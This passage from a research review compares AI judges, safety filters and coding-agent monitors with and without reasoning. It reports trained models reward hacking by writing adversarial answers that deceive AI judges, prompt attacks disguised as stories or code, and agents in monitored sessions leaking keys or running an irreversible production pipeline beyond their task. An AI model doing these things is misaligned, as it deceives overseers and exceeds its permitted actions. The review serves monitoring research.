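A Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters scored 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without, which is no real difference. T5-base, an older and smaller model, scored 72.97% with reasoning and 80.02% without. Na puts less weight on the T5 result because T5 may be poor at generating a long text and then a verdict. The Llama result suggests that reasoning didn't help, but not that it did harm.

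Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter model that reads the whole text at once and scores the possible labels without writing anything. It reached an F1 of 82.9%, slightly above the 82.05% of the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, using about a hundredth of the computation. At 1% false positives, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while the reasoning filter caught 10.1%. The two models differ in design as well as in whether they reason, so we can't attribute this gap to reasoning alone. But it is close to the gap that Chegini and colleagues found within a single model.

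Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that reasoning helped. They gave GPT-4o existing safety data with the correct labels, had it write reasoning steps, and trained Llama models to reproduce the steps and the verdict. They then trained the models further on cases where repeated attempts had produced both right and wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 84.1% across detecting harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. A model of the same size trained on the original data without reasoning averaged 67.5%.

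Most of the disagreement comes from the scores of the versions without reasoning. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, Liu and colleagues report 74.7% without reasoning and 81.0% after the first stage of training with it. Na's version without reasoning, built on the same base model and the same collection of cases, reached 81.4%. Something other than the missing reasoning seems to have held back Liu and colleagues' baseline. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter baseline on one source of data instead of four, its average was 78.9%, and its score for detecting refusals was 87.7% instead of 56.6%. Adding data should not normally lower scores like this, so the mixture may have contained inconsistent or missing labels. Whatever the cause, Na's experiment is the better test of reasoning.

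The test is still limited, because Na trained each version for only one pass through the data and adjusted only a small part of the Llama model's weights. Learning to write useful reasoning may take more training than learning to write one label. In the comparison at 3 billion parameters, Na tested the released GuardReasoner against LeanGuard, not against the same base model trained without reasoning.

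Na also cautions that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help much. A single direction in LeanGuard's internal representation separated harmful from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.926. If a simple boundary separates the cases that well, a chain of thought has little to add. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that combine several rules or require the judge to look something up.

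*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The three NVIDIA researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the average F1 only from 0.832 to 0.841 on ordinary safety tests, but from 0.845 to 0.878 on policies that the model had not seen in training. Nearly all of the second gain came from a test called CoSA, where the score rose from 0.818 to 0.882. CoSA's policies can contradict the usual rules, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The judge then has to apply the rules it is given instead of those it learned in training. Reasoning seems more promising for this than for recognising familiar kinds of harm.

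Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. With reasoning off, it scored an F1 of 0.847 on ordinary safety tests, higher than the model trained only on labels. A developer may therefore be able to train on written reasoning and still get fast verdicts afterwards. Training on one-sentence explanations worked as well on the ordinary tests as training on explanations averaging 15 sentences, but it lost much of the gain on new policies (0.854 vs. 0.878).

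### Reasoning written after the verdict is settled

If reasoning barely changes a filter's accuracy, the model may have already reached its verdict, and the chain of thought may only justify it. In one of two tests for this, Na sampled several chains of thought for the same text and took a majority vote. The vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs.

The other used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state, the numbers inside the model as it processes a token. Na trained the probe on hidden states from the point where the model gave its verdict, then applied it to states from the beginning and middle of the chain. The probe's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. The information needed for the verdict was apparently present before the model had written much of its reasoning.

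The repeated chains are weaker evidence than they seem, because we would expect stable verdicts whether the reasoning reliably reaches a decision or merely justifies one already made. Someone who works out a long multiplication ten times should get the same answer each time, even if they didn't know it before they began. The probe is more direct evidence, although a flat average can hide individual texts that moved in opposite directions.

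Reasoning does change some verdicts in models without this special training. The untrained Llama in the Apple experiment cleared 705 of its own false alarms after reasoning. Training may explain the difference, because GuardReasoner learned from chains that GPT-4o had written to support a known label. Those chains show how to argue for a verdict, but few show how to discover that a first impression was wrong. Even if the verdict is settled early, the chain could still make the probability of the verdict word more extreme, so Na's result is compatible with the sharpening that Chegini and colleagues observed.

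In a related study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined how four open reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters decide whether to refuse a user's request. This concerns a model's own conduct, not its ability to judge other texts. A probe trained on the hidden state at the first token of the chain of thought predicted whether the model would eventually refuse or comply, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The word at that position predicted almost nothing, so the signal was in the hidden state rather than the opening word.

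Ri and colleagues then cut chains of thought short and let the models answer from there. Once they fixed the first 20% of a chain, repeated answers to the same request mostly agreed. Many chains contained passages that looked like a change of mind, from refusal towards compliance or the reverse. In 71% to 92% of these cases, the passage had no statistically significant effect on the model's final decision. The rest nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested.

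Turning on thinking changed the majority decision for up to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. But no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three complied more often with both, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often. Thinking had an effect like moving a filter's threshold, and didn't clearly improve the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

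These results make Na's interpretation more plausible, but they cannot show that it holds for judges. A model that answers requests is trained to balance being helpful against avoiding harm, whereas a judge only has to label the text, and the developer can choose the threshold afterwards. Ri and colleagues also point out that deciding early is not a problem when the request is clear.

Some newer filters are built so that the explanation cannot affect the verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model that gives the risk category in its first token and writes an explanation only when someone needs one, such as for an audit. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes one that reasons in its hidden states and turns that reasoning into readable text on request. Both designs save time because nobody will review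 the great majority of texts. The explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict, so an auditor should treat it as an argument for the verdict.

### More thinking on top of written reasoning

Detecting prompt attacks is harder than ordinary safety filtering. A prompt attack is a message designed to get round a chatbot's rules, and it may hide a harmful request inside a story, a piece of code or an appeal for urgent help. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested AI judges on 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 attacks generated by another AI model. The harmless prompts included blunt instructions that resembled attacks, such as an order to restore an earlier version of a document.

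In a test of several Gemini, Claude and GPT models, every model had a lower F1 score with its built-in thinking on than with it off. The thinking budgets were small (1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude, and the "low" setting for GPT), so the result does not rule out a benefit from longer thinking. Some of the differences could also be noise, because one more missed attack lowers recall by 0.6 percentage points, but noise would be unlikely to lower the score of every model.

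Even with thinking off, the judge still did some reasoning, because the prompt made it identify what the user wanted, assess the possible harm, draft a verdict and criticise the draft before giving its final answer. With every model tested, this prompt produced a higher F1 than a standard one from OpenAI that asked for a verdict more directly. The prompts also differed in other ways, including their definitions of an attack, so the extra steps may not explain all of the improvement. Most likely, a short, well-designed set of checks helped, and more open-ended thinking before those checks did not.

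The same experiment shows that a judge can write out its reasoning and still raise very few false alarms. With thinking off, GPT-5.1 caught 78.6% of the attacks, and 97.7% of its flags were correct, which works out to three false alarms among the 770 harmless prompts, or 0.4%. Gemini 3 Flash caught more attacks (91.8%), but its precision implies a false alarm rate of about 4.8%. As on CovidQA, an accurate enough judge can meet a strict limit without relying much on the threshold. Le and colleagues did not test the same checklist questions with an immediate verdict, so fast scores might have done better or worse.

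The scoring method would make a stricter limit on false alarms difficult to enforce. The judge states low, medium or high confidence, which gives only six scores once combined with the verdict. If a Gemini judge still raises too many false alarms at the highest score, the operator has no higher threshold to choose.

*GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, found a similar pattern with two other models. Turning on thinking mode in GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered nearly all the main measures on one of its two tasks and gave a small, inconsistent benefit on the other. The proposed explanation is that long reasoning led the models away from the literal wording of the rules. This appears to conflict with the NVIDIA finding that reasoning helps with unfamiliar policies. A difference in training may explain the conflict, since the NVIDIA model had learned from reasoning about written safety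 rules, whereas the other two used their general-purpose thinking modes. Neither experiment directly tested whether training made the difference.

### What newer reasoning filters report

Most of the evidence for reasoning filters is still F1 scores, which measure performance at one threshold and give little indication of performance at a stricter one. Liu and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. On one test set, GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on this measure, compared with 83.0% for R2-Guard, an earlier filter that uses logical rules. This shows that a reasoning filter can rank texts well, but because R2-Guard is a different system, the comparison doesn't show how the same model would perform with reasoning off.

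*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the measure an operator needs. It reports recall at 90% precision, the share of harmful texts a filter catches when at least nine in ten flags are correct. Here too, reasoning pushed scores toward the extremes, which led to poor results on this measure. The two remedies were averaging scores over several sampled reasoning chains and asking the model to reconsider its initial decision. Averaging multiplies the computation needed for every check.

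A 90% precision requirement is stricter when harmful texts are rarer. A filter that meets it can raise at most one false alarm for every nine correct flags. If 100 of 10,000 texts are harmful and the filter catches 80 of them, it can wrongly flag only about nine of the 9,900 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 0.09%. If half the texts are harmful and it again catches 80%, it can wrongly flag 444 of the 5,000 harmless ones, or 8.9%. A result from a balanced test set may therefore be a poor guide to a filter's performance in ordinary use, where harmful texts are rare.

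Reasoning in hidden states might avoid some of these problems. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces the written chain of reasoning with a short series of internal updates. It improves on GuardReasoner's average F1 by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points while using at least 80 times fewer reasoning steps. That gain does not show whether the scores remain useful under a strict limit on false positives. In the Apple experiment, reasoning raised the trained Llama's accuracy by almost four points but cut its recall at 1% false positives by about two-thirds.

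## Choosing the better of two answers

A judge that picks the better of two answers has no threshold to set, unlike a safety filter, and reasoning has its best record on this task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, in thinking and non-thinking mode on the same pairs of answers from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 620 difficult pairs, about half of which test college-level knowledge.

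On the data used to test a routing method, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and coding on all three benchmarks.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports the percentage of correct verdicts by subject for small models from the same family. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, seeing each pair in both orders.

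| Judge | Reasoning | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

All three judges gained about 20 points in mathematics and code. In hard chat, where many of the worse answers are written to look attractive, the gain grew with the size of the judge, from 2 points to almost 19. A very small model apparently cannot recognize these answers as worse, however long it reasons. In safety, the two smaller judges gained almost nothing.

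On ordinary chat, reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by only one point, to 96.1%, and the judge reached the same score by pooling three verdicts given with reasoning off. A smaller test in 23 other languages gave similar results. With reasoning, accuracy on ordinary chat fell in twelve languages, rose in ten and stayed the same in one, with almost no change on average. Accuracy on hard chat rose in all 23.

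### Verdicts corrected and verdicts spoiled

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also reports how often only one of the two modes was right. These figures match the 4-billion-parameter judge and provide real values for the break-even formula in the opening section. The last three columns are calculated from the reported shares.

| Subject | Accuracy, reasoning off | Errors corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
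|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.3% | 56% | 1.9% | 96.7% |
| Hard chat | 60.2% | 57% | 6.6% | 89.6% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 39% | 3.2% | 92.4% |
| Mathematics and code | 81.6% | 90% | 2.1% | 97.7% |

Reasoning helped in every subject because the judge scored below its break-even point, though by less than two points in ordinary chat. Reasoning changed the smallest share of right verdicts to wrong ones in ordinary chat and the largest in hard chat. Easy pairs gained little because there were few errors to correct, not because the judge was especially likely to abandon a right answer.

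The rates are rough. The judge chooses its words partly at random, so two runs in the same mode would also disagree on some pairs, which adds to both corrections and spoiled verdicts. Accuracy in mathematics and code with reasoning off is also several points higher here than in the previous table, and the paper does not explain why.

Zhang and colleagues give examples of both kinds of change. One mathematics problem required counting the factors of 7 in 1 × 2 × … × 50. There are eight, because seven of the numbers are multiples of 7 and 49 contributes a second factor. With reasoning off, the judge preferred the answer with fuller explanations, although that answer had undercounted the factors from 49. With reasoning on, the judge worked out the count and chose the other answer.

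The verdict that reasoning turned from right to wrong was on a medical question with a tuning fork among its options. With reasoning off, the judge correctly chose answer B, which had picked option (D). With reasoning on, it criticised B for bringing up the patient's dominant arm and for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one. It then decided that the question was mainly about the sense of vibration, which pointed to option (I), and chose answer A.

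Zhang and colleagues present this as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations, and the complaint about the two frequencies fits that description. But the judgement made without reasoning was not obviously well founded either. In both examples, the judge with reasoning off praised the more detailed answer, which happened to be the right one only in the medical case.

### What the extra thinking costs

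The two papers seem to differ on how much computation reasoning adds. Zhang and colleagues report that the two larger judges used about 6 times as many tokens when they always reasoned as when they did not, and the smallest used 19 times as many. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that reasoning took less than twice the computation.

The ratios differ mostly because Zhang and colleagues count only the tokens the judge generates, whereas the other paper also counts the computation needed to read the question and both answers, which is the same in either mode. In the other paper's figures, the 4-billion-parameter judge uses between 3.6 times (safety) and 7.3 times (mathematics and code) as much computation to generate text with thinking as without, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' result. Their larger ratio is the better guide to waiting time, because a model reads a prompt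 all at once but writes one token at a time.

### A router with a budget

Reasoning justifies the extra computation on only some pairs, so Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), a small program that decides for each pair whether the judge should reason.

They first ran the judge in both modes on 40,000 pairs, half from a general collection and half from mathematics and code. For each mode they recorded whether the verdict was right and how many tokens it took. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, processed the question and the two answers. A small neural network then learned to turn those numbers into a probability of switching reasoning on. Its goal was to

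maximise the average of r(z, a), while keeping the average of c(z, a) at or below C

Here z is a question with its two answers, and a is 1 if the judge reasons and 0 if it does not. The reward r is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost, and C is the budget. A verdict without reasoning has a cost of 1, so a budget of 2 allows an average cost of twice that.

To keep to the budget, the training procedure puts a price, λ, on each unit of cost. It raises the price when the router overspends and lowers it when the router has budget to spare. Apart from some smoothing, the router should then turn reasoning on for a pair if

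increase in the chance of a right verdict > λ × extra cost

Suppose reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right verdict by more than 0.02 for each extra unit of computation. On a mathematics pair, reasoning might use 8 extra units and raise the chance from 0.70 to 0.95. The gain of 0.25 exceeds the required 0.16, so the judge should reason. On a chat pair, reasoning might use 3 extra units and raise the chance from 0.95 to 0.96. The gain of 0.01 is less than the required 0.06, so the judge should answer without reasoning.

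A router trained on one mix of cases may do badly when the mix changes. RACER therefore optimises for the worst mix within a set distance of the training data, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Finding the worst mix turns out to be simple, because it only requires giving each training case a new weight:

weight for accuracy ∝ exp((average r − r) / τ)

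weight for cost ∝ exp((c − average c) / τ)

The first formula gives more weight to cases with wrong verdicts, and the second to expensive cases. A smaller τ makes the router more cautious. With τ = 1, the value used for accuracy in the main benchmark test, a wrong verdict weighs about 2.7 times as much as a right one. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, those wrong verdicts make up about 40% of the total weight.

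In one test of the cost guard, the researchers trained the router on safety pairs, where reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as not reasoning, and then moved it to pairs where it cost 4.7 times as much. With the cost guard, the router stayed within its budget of 2 but was less accurate than the versions without it. When the new cases cost less than the training cases, every version stayed within budget and the accuracy guard gave the best results. An operator deciding whether to use the cost guard therefore has to guess whether new cases will cost more or less than the training cases. The researchers left the cost guard off in the main benchmark test.

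RACER also worked with a different pair of judges, Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| Reason on random pairs, as often as RACER with a budget of 2 | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

RACER nearly matched the judge that always reasoned while using half the compute, and with a budget of 3 it scored one point higher. A router can beat constant reasoning only if reasoning spoils some verdicts, so there seem to be recognisable kinds of pair that the judge handles better without it, although the lead is small. RACER also used less compute than random selection at the same rate of reasoning, so it was choosing pairs that needed shorter chains of thought.

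RACER's gains over more sophisticated routers were smaller. With a budget of 4, it beat the best of three earlier routers by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the judge. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, it reached 90.0%, compared with 88.9% for the best earlier router, but it also used more of the budget (3.9 vs. 3.4). The comparison is fairer with the 4-billion-parameter judge, where both routers used 3.4 and RACER led by 85.8% to 84.7%. Most of the benefit comes from using any sensible router, and which one matters less.

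Asking the judge whether it needs to reason about a pair does not work. Qwen3 models answered yes more than 99% of the time, so accuracy and compute use were practically the same as with reasoning always on.

### Easy pairs can suffer when the explanation goes

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against the idea that reasoning mainly harms easy judgements. If it did, removing reasoning should help most when one answer is clearly better, but the paper found roughly the opposite. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality.

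SAGE measures a judge's consistency without correct labels. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question, in both orders, and may declare a tie. One measure of inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. A second is the number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. For example, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has contradicted itself even if it gives the same verdicts in both orders.

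Feng and colleagues tested thirteen judges with two prompts, one that asked for an explanation before the verdict and one that allowed only the verdict. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent pairs for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
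| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

On easy pairs, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent without the explanation. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six stayed about the same or improved. The difference was largest in mathematics, where twelve judges became less consistent on easy pairs but nine became more consistent on hard ones. These results are evidence against a simple rule that reasoning harms easy judgements and helps hard ones.

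Feng and colleagues suggest that only strong judges can do without the explanation on hard pairs. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B fit that account, but other judges do not. Without the explanation, GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, improved considerably, the tiny Qwen3-4B barely changed, and GPT-5-Chat got slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also changed little, but this is weak evidence about the effect of turning reasoning off. Both are reasoning models and may have reasoned before the verdict even when the prompt allowed no explanation.

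A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on SAGE. This could matter for the hard mathematics questions, where several answers by the same capable model may all be correct, and a judge that declared more ties would look more consistent. Across the thirteen judges, however, inconsistency closely tracked the error rate on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. That supports using SAGE to compare judges, but it does not guarantee that changing the prompt will affect a given judge's accuracy and consistency in the same way.

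Other results from the same study suggest that an explanation helps when it keeps the judge's standards steady. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to all fifteen pairs, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. They conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. Greater reasoning effort in GPT-OSS-120B also helped slightly. But when several copies of Qwen3-4B debated each pair in different roles, inconsistency rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones.

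### Scoring translations and summaries

Developers have also tried reasoning models as judges that score one answer at a time instead of choosing between two. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, had reasoning and ordinary models score individual translations and summaries, and measured how well those scores correlated with human scores.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, mostly did worse than V3. The correlation fell from 0.490 to 0.364 for English-to-German translations and from 0.512 to 0.441 for Chinese-to-English, but barely changed for Hebrew-to-English. For summaries, the average across four aspects of quality fell from 0.399 to 0.351. Smaller models trained on R1's reasoning also generally did worse than their ordinary counterparts.

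The one large exception was judging whether a summary agreed with its source, where R1's correlation was 0.565 and V3's was 0.331. This task resembles the hallucination detection in the previous section, where reasoning often improved the overall ranking. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's reasoning did worse than ordinary Llama at judging agreement with the source (0.228 vs. 0.293).

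These comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of the training that produced it. OpenAI's o3-mini allows a cleaner comparison because a developer can set the same model to low, medium or high effort. When it had to list the errors in English-to-German translations and grade their severity, the correlation rose with effort, from 0.471 to 0.517 to 0.577. The correlation stayed at about 0.335 at every setting when o3-mini gave general ratings of summaries.

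A reasoning model can find the right faults and still misjudge how serious they are. In one example from Larionov and colleagues, R1 went through a translation phrase by phrase and found two minor problems of wording and structure, but overestimated their severity. Human raters may give such faults little weight, so a thorough search for errors can move the model's score away from theirs.

### Why the studies disagree

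The studies disagree partly because they use "reasoning off" to mean different things. Wang and colleagues compared an immediate score with one that followed a short explanation. Zhang and colleagues had their judges write a short explanation even with thinking off, and compared that with a long chain of thought. The computation figures in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also imply that its judges wrote more than a bare verdict in non-thinking mode.

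All three results could be right if a brief comment makes a judge commit too early, while a long chain lets it check its work. The mathematics and code pairs in RewardBench fit this explanation. On those pairs, Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 12 points when it first wrote a few words about quality and the researchers scored it by the mean, while Qwen3-4B gained 19 points from thinking at length. But the two models also had different training, and nobody in these studies ran one judge at all three lengths, so the explanation is untested.

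The effect of an explanation also depends on whether the judge scores replies or picks the better one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an explanation made Llama-3.1-8B's judgments worse when it gave scores but better when it picked a reply directly. Feng and colleagues found that an explanation also made the model's choices more consistent. Even a strong judge can reach different verdicts with the two methods. GPT-5-Chat's separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons on only 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones.

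The studies of pairs also record only the printed choice, so they would not detect a loss of slight preferences like the one that separated the mean from the mode. They also do not measure recall at a strict false positive rate.

Changing the prompt can improve a judge's accuracy more than reasoning does. On safety pairs, a written rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it only to 87.7%. The rubric raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%, while thinking added almost nothing. Thinking left errors that the rubric corrected, apparently because the judges needed to be told which standard to apply.

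That comparison gives the rubrics an advantage, though, because the researchers wrote a separate one for each part of the test set and specified in several that the correct behaviour is to refuse. A judge in ordinary use would first have to work out whether a request deserved a refusal, which is often the difficult part. The smallest judge did worse with the rubric than without it (44.0% vs. 47.8%). The paper reports no results for a rubric combined with thinking, which might have done better than either alone.

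### Training a model against a reasoning judge

Developers also use judges to train other models. The model in training writes answers, a judge rates them, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This is useful for tasks such as essay writing, where no program can check the answer. Training is also a harder test for the judge than a fixed set of pairs, because the model will learn to exploit any weakness in the judge that earns it a higher rating, which researchers call reward hacking.

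*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges in this role. The researchers trained smaller judges of both kinds on the preferences of GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model that served as the standard of quality. They then trained models against the smaller judges and had GPT-OSS-120B rate the results.

Models trained against the judges without reasoning easily fell into reward hacking. Models trained against reasoning judges could earn high ratings from GPT-OSS-120B, but they did so by learning to write adversarial answers that deceive AI judges. The same answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that relies on an AI judge.

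Reasoning therefore made the judge harder to exploit in simple ways, but the models found methods that also worked on other judges. This failure may be harder to notice, because a developer who checks the trained model with a second, stronger AI judge will see good results. Training also tends to involve close comparisons between answers from a single model, which the hard version of SAGE imitates. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge there when it gave explanations, changed its verdict on a quarter of those pairs when the answers swapped places.

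## Grading the work sessions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands for a user. Its monitor may have to find one harmful command in a long record of ordinary work, while a judge of single answers usually has everything it needs in a few paragraphs. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), sixteen models graded the same work sessions with built-in thinking off and with it set to high. Thinking helped the small models and made almost no difference to the strongest ones.

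The researchers, who also build monitors, had an AI model insert failures into real coding sessions. The failures were of five kinds: exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of security problems. A filter then removed implausible cases, leaving 2,904 sessions. Each judge read the whole session with a rubric for one kind of failure, then rated the severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

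Two measures compare these scores with a set of reference scores:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

mean absolute error = Σ |judge's score − reference score| / n

In these formulas, n is the number of sessions, and d is the difference between the judge's rank for a session and its reference rank. The first formula assumes no ties. With ties, each tied session gets the average of the ranks it shares, and the calculation changes slightly. Suppose four sessions have reference scores of 2, 4, 6 and 9. A judge that gives 1, 2, 3 and 5 has a perfect rank correlation of 1, but its scores are off by 2.5 points on average. A judge that gives 4, 2, 6 and 9 is off by 1 point on average, but its rank correlation is 0.8 because it swapped the first two sessions. Rank correlation matters to a reviewer who wants to read the fifty worst sessions, and the average error matters if every score above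 8 triggers an alert.

Choosing a better model made a larger difference than turning on thinking. With thinking off, three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) had rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.89. Thinking raised the small models' correlations by 0.06 to 0.09. Claude Opus 4.8, the best single judge, gained 0.012 to reach 0.90, and its average error fell by 0.12 points. Most other leading models showed no clear change. GPT-5.5's error fell by 0.05 points, for an extra ten cents per session.

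### Thinking off, but still reasoning

Both settings required a detailed written rationale, and the score typically first appeared 60% to 80% of the way through the output. Even with thinking off, a judge had therefore written out much of its reasoning before giving a score, so these results do not show how the judges would have done with an immediate verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot run with thinking off, so the comparison understates whatever effect thinking has on them.

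Average rationale length ranged from about 1,100 characters for the tersest models to 2,800 for the wordiest. Length had almost no correlation with quality (−0.08 with the average error and 0.11 with the rank correlation). Apollo Research concluded that longer rationales do not cause better judgement, but a comparison between sixteen different models cannot establish that, because any one model might still judge better if it wrote more.

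Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) tested the effect of removing written reasoning. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 1,094 sessions. The full prompt told them to describe the context, separate the agent's actions from the user's, list every possible instance of the failure and analyse each one before scoring. When the researchers told the models to score without writing this out, and kept the rest of the prompt nearly the same, the average error rose by 0.254 points and the rank correlation fell by 0.073. Both changes were larger than the researchers' estimate of the noise.

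They also tried removing the whole step-by-step procedure and varying the built-in thinking. The table gives the average error in points, so lower is better. The second row is calculated from the differences they report.

| Prompt | Thinking off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, with the full procedure | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| No written reasoning or procedure | 1.305 | 1.091 | 1.056 |

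Built-in thinking made up for most of the missing written reasoning, but added nothing when judges wrote out their reasoning. This probably explains why the strongest judges gained so little in the first study. The follow-up also compares a written analysis with an immediate verdict, which the prompt-attack experiment by Le and colleagues did not do. It left out the small models that had gained from thinking, so it is still unclear why thinking helped them when they were already writing a rationale.

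Removing written reasoning raised the error by 0.406 points for exposed personal data and 0.371 for exposed credentials, but only 0.045 for ignored instructions. One plausible reason for the difference is that a monitor finds a leaked password by checking the session item by item, whereas deciding whether an agent followed the user's wishes depends more on an overall reading.

Extra thinking sometimes made grading less accurate. With the full prompt, setting GPT-5.4's thinking to high increased its error from 0.788 to 1.009 for ignored instructions and from 0.711 to 0.959 for deletions. It reduced the error for security problems from 1.151 to 0.995. The two increases are the largest of fifteen such comparisons, each based on a little over 200 sessions, so chance may have exaggerated them.

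In both studies, the reference scores came from several AI models that knew what failure had been inserted. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. The scores are still a weakness, because a judge can do well by sharing the reference models' biases, and it may agree with them only because it works through similar steps.

The studies also used only the printed scores. Using the probabilities behind those scores, as Wang and colleagues did, might have recovered some of the loss. It probably would not have recovered all of it, because the small judges in Wang's experiment did slightly better when they gave no explanation, even on printed scores.

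### Averaging different models

Some errors persist no matter how many times a judge repeats its reasoning. In one session, an agent meant to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored it 2 because the fix was correct and the system was internal. GPT-5.5 scored it 7.

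A judge's error on a session consists of a bias that recurs on every run and a part that varies between runs. Averaging several runs of one model reduces only the part that varies. If Sonnet 4.6 discounts the violation every time, its average stays near 2, while averaging its score with GPT-5.5's gives 4.5. Averaging across models can also make the score less accurate. In another session, an agent had saved a website token that was public by design, and the reference severity was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7, so their average of 4 is further from the reference than Gemini's score alone.

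Over the whole set, Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different models consistently beat averaging repeated runs of one model. The largest models gained little from repeated runs. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error of any single judge, at 0.90 points. Averaging its scores with those of Opus 4.8 reduced the error to 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. The researchers chose and tested these combinations on the same sessions, so the gains are probably somewhat smaller on new ones.

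Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes. If two judges' errors have the same spread and a correlation of r, then

spread of the average error = spread of one judge's error × √((1 + r) / 2)

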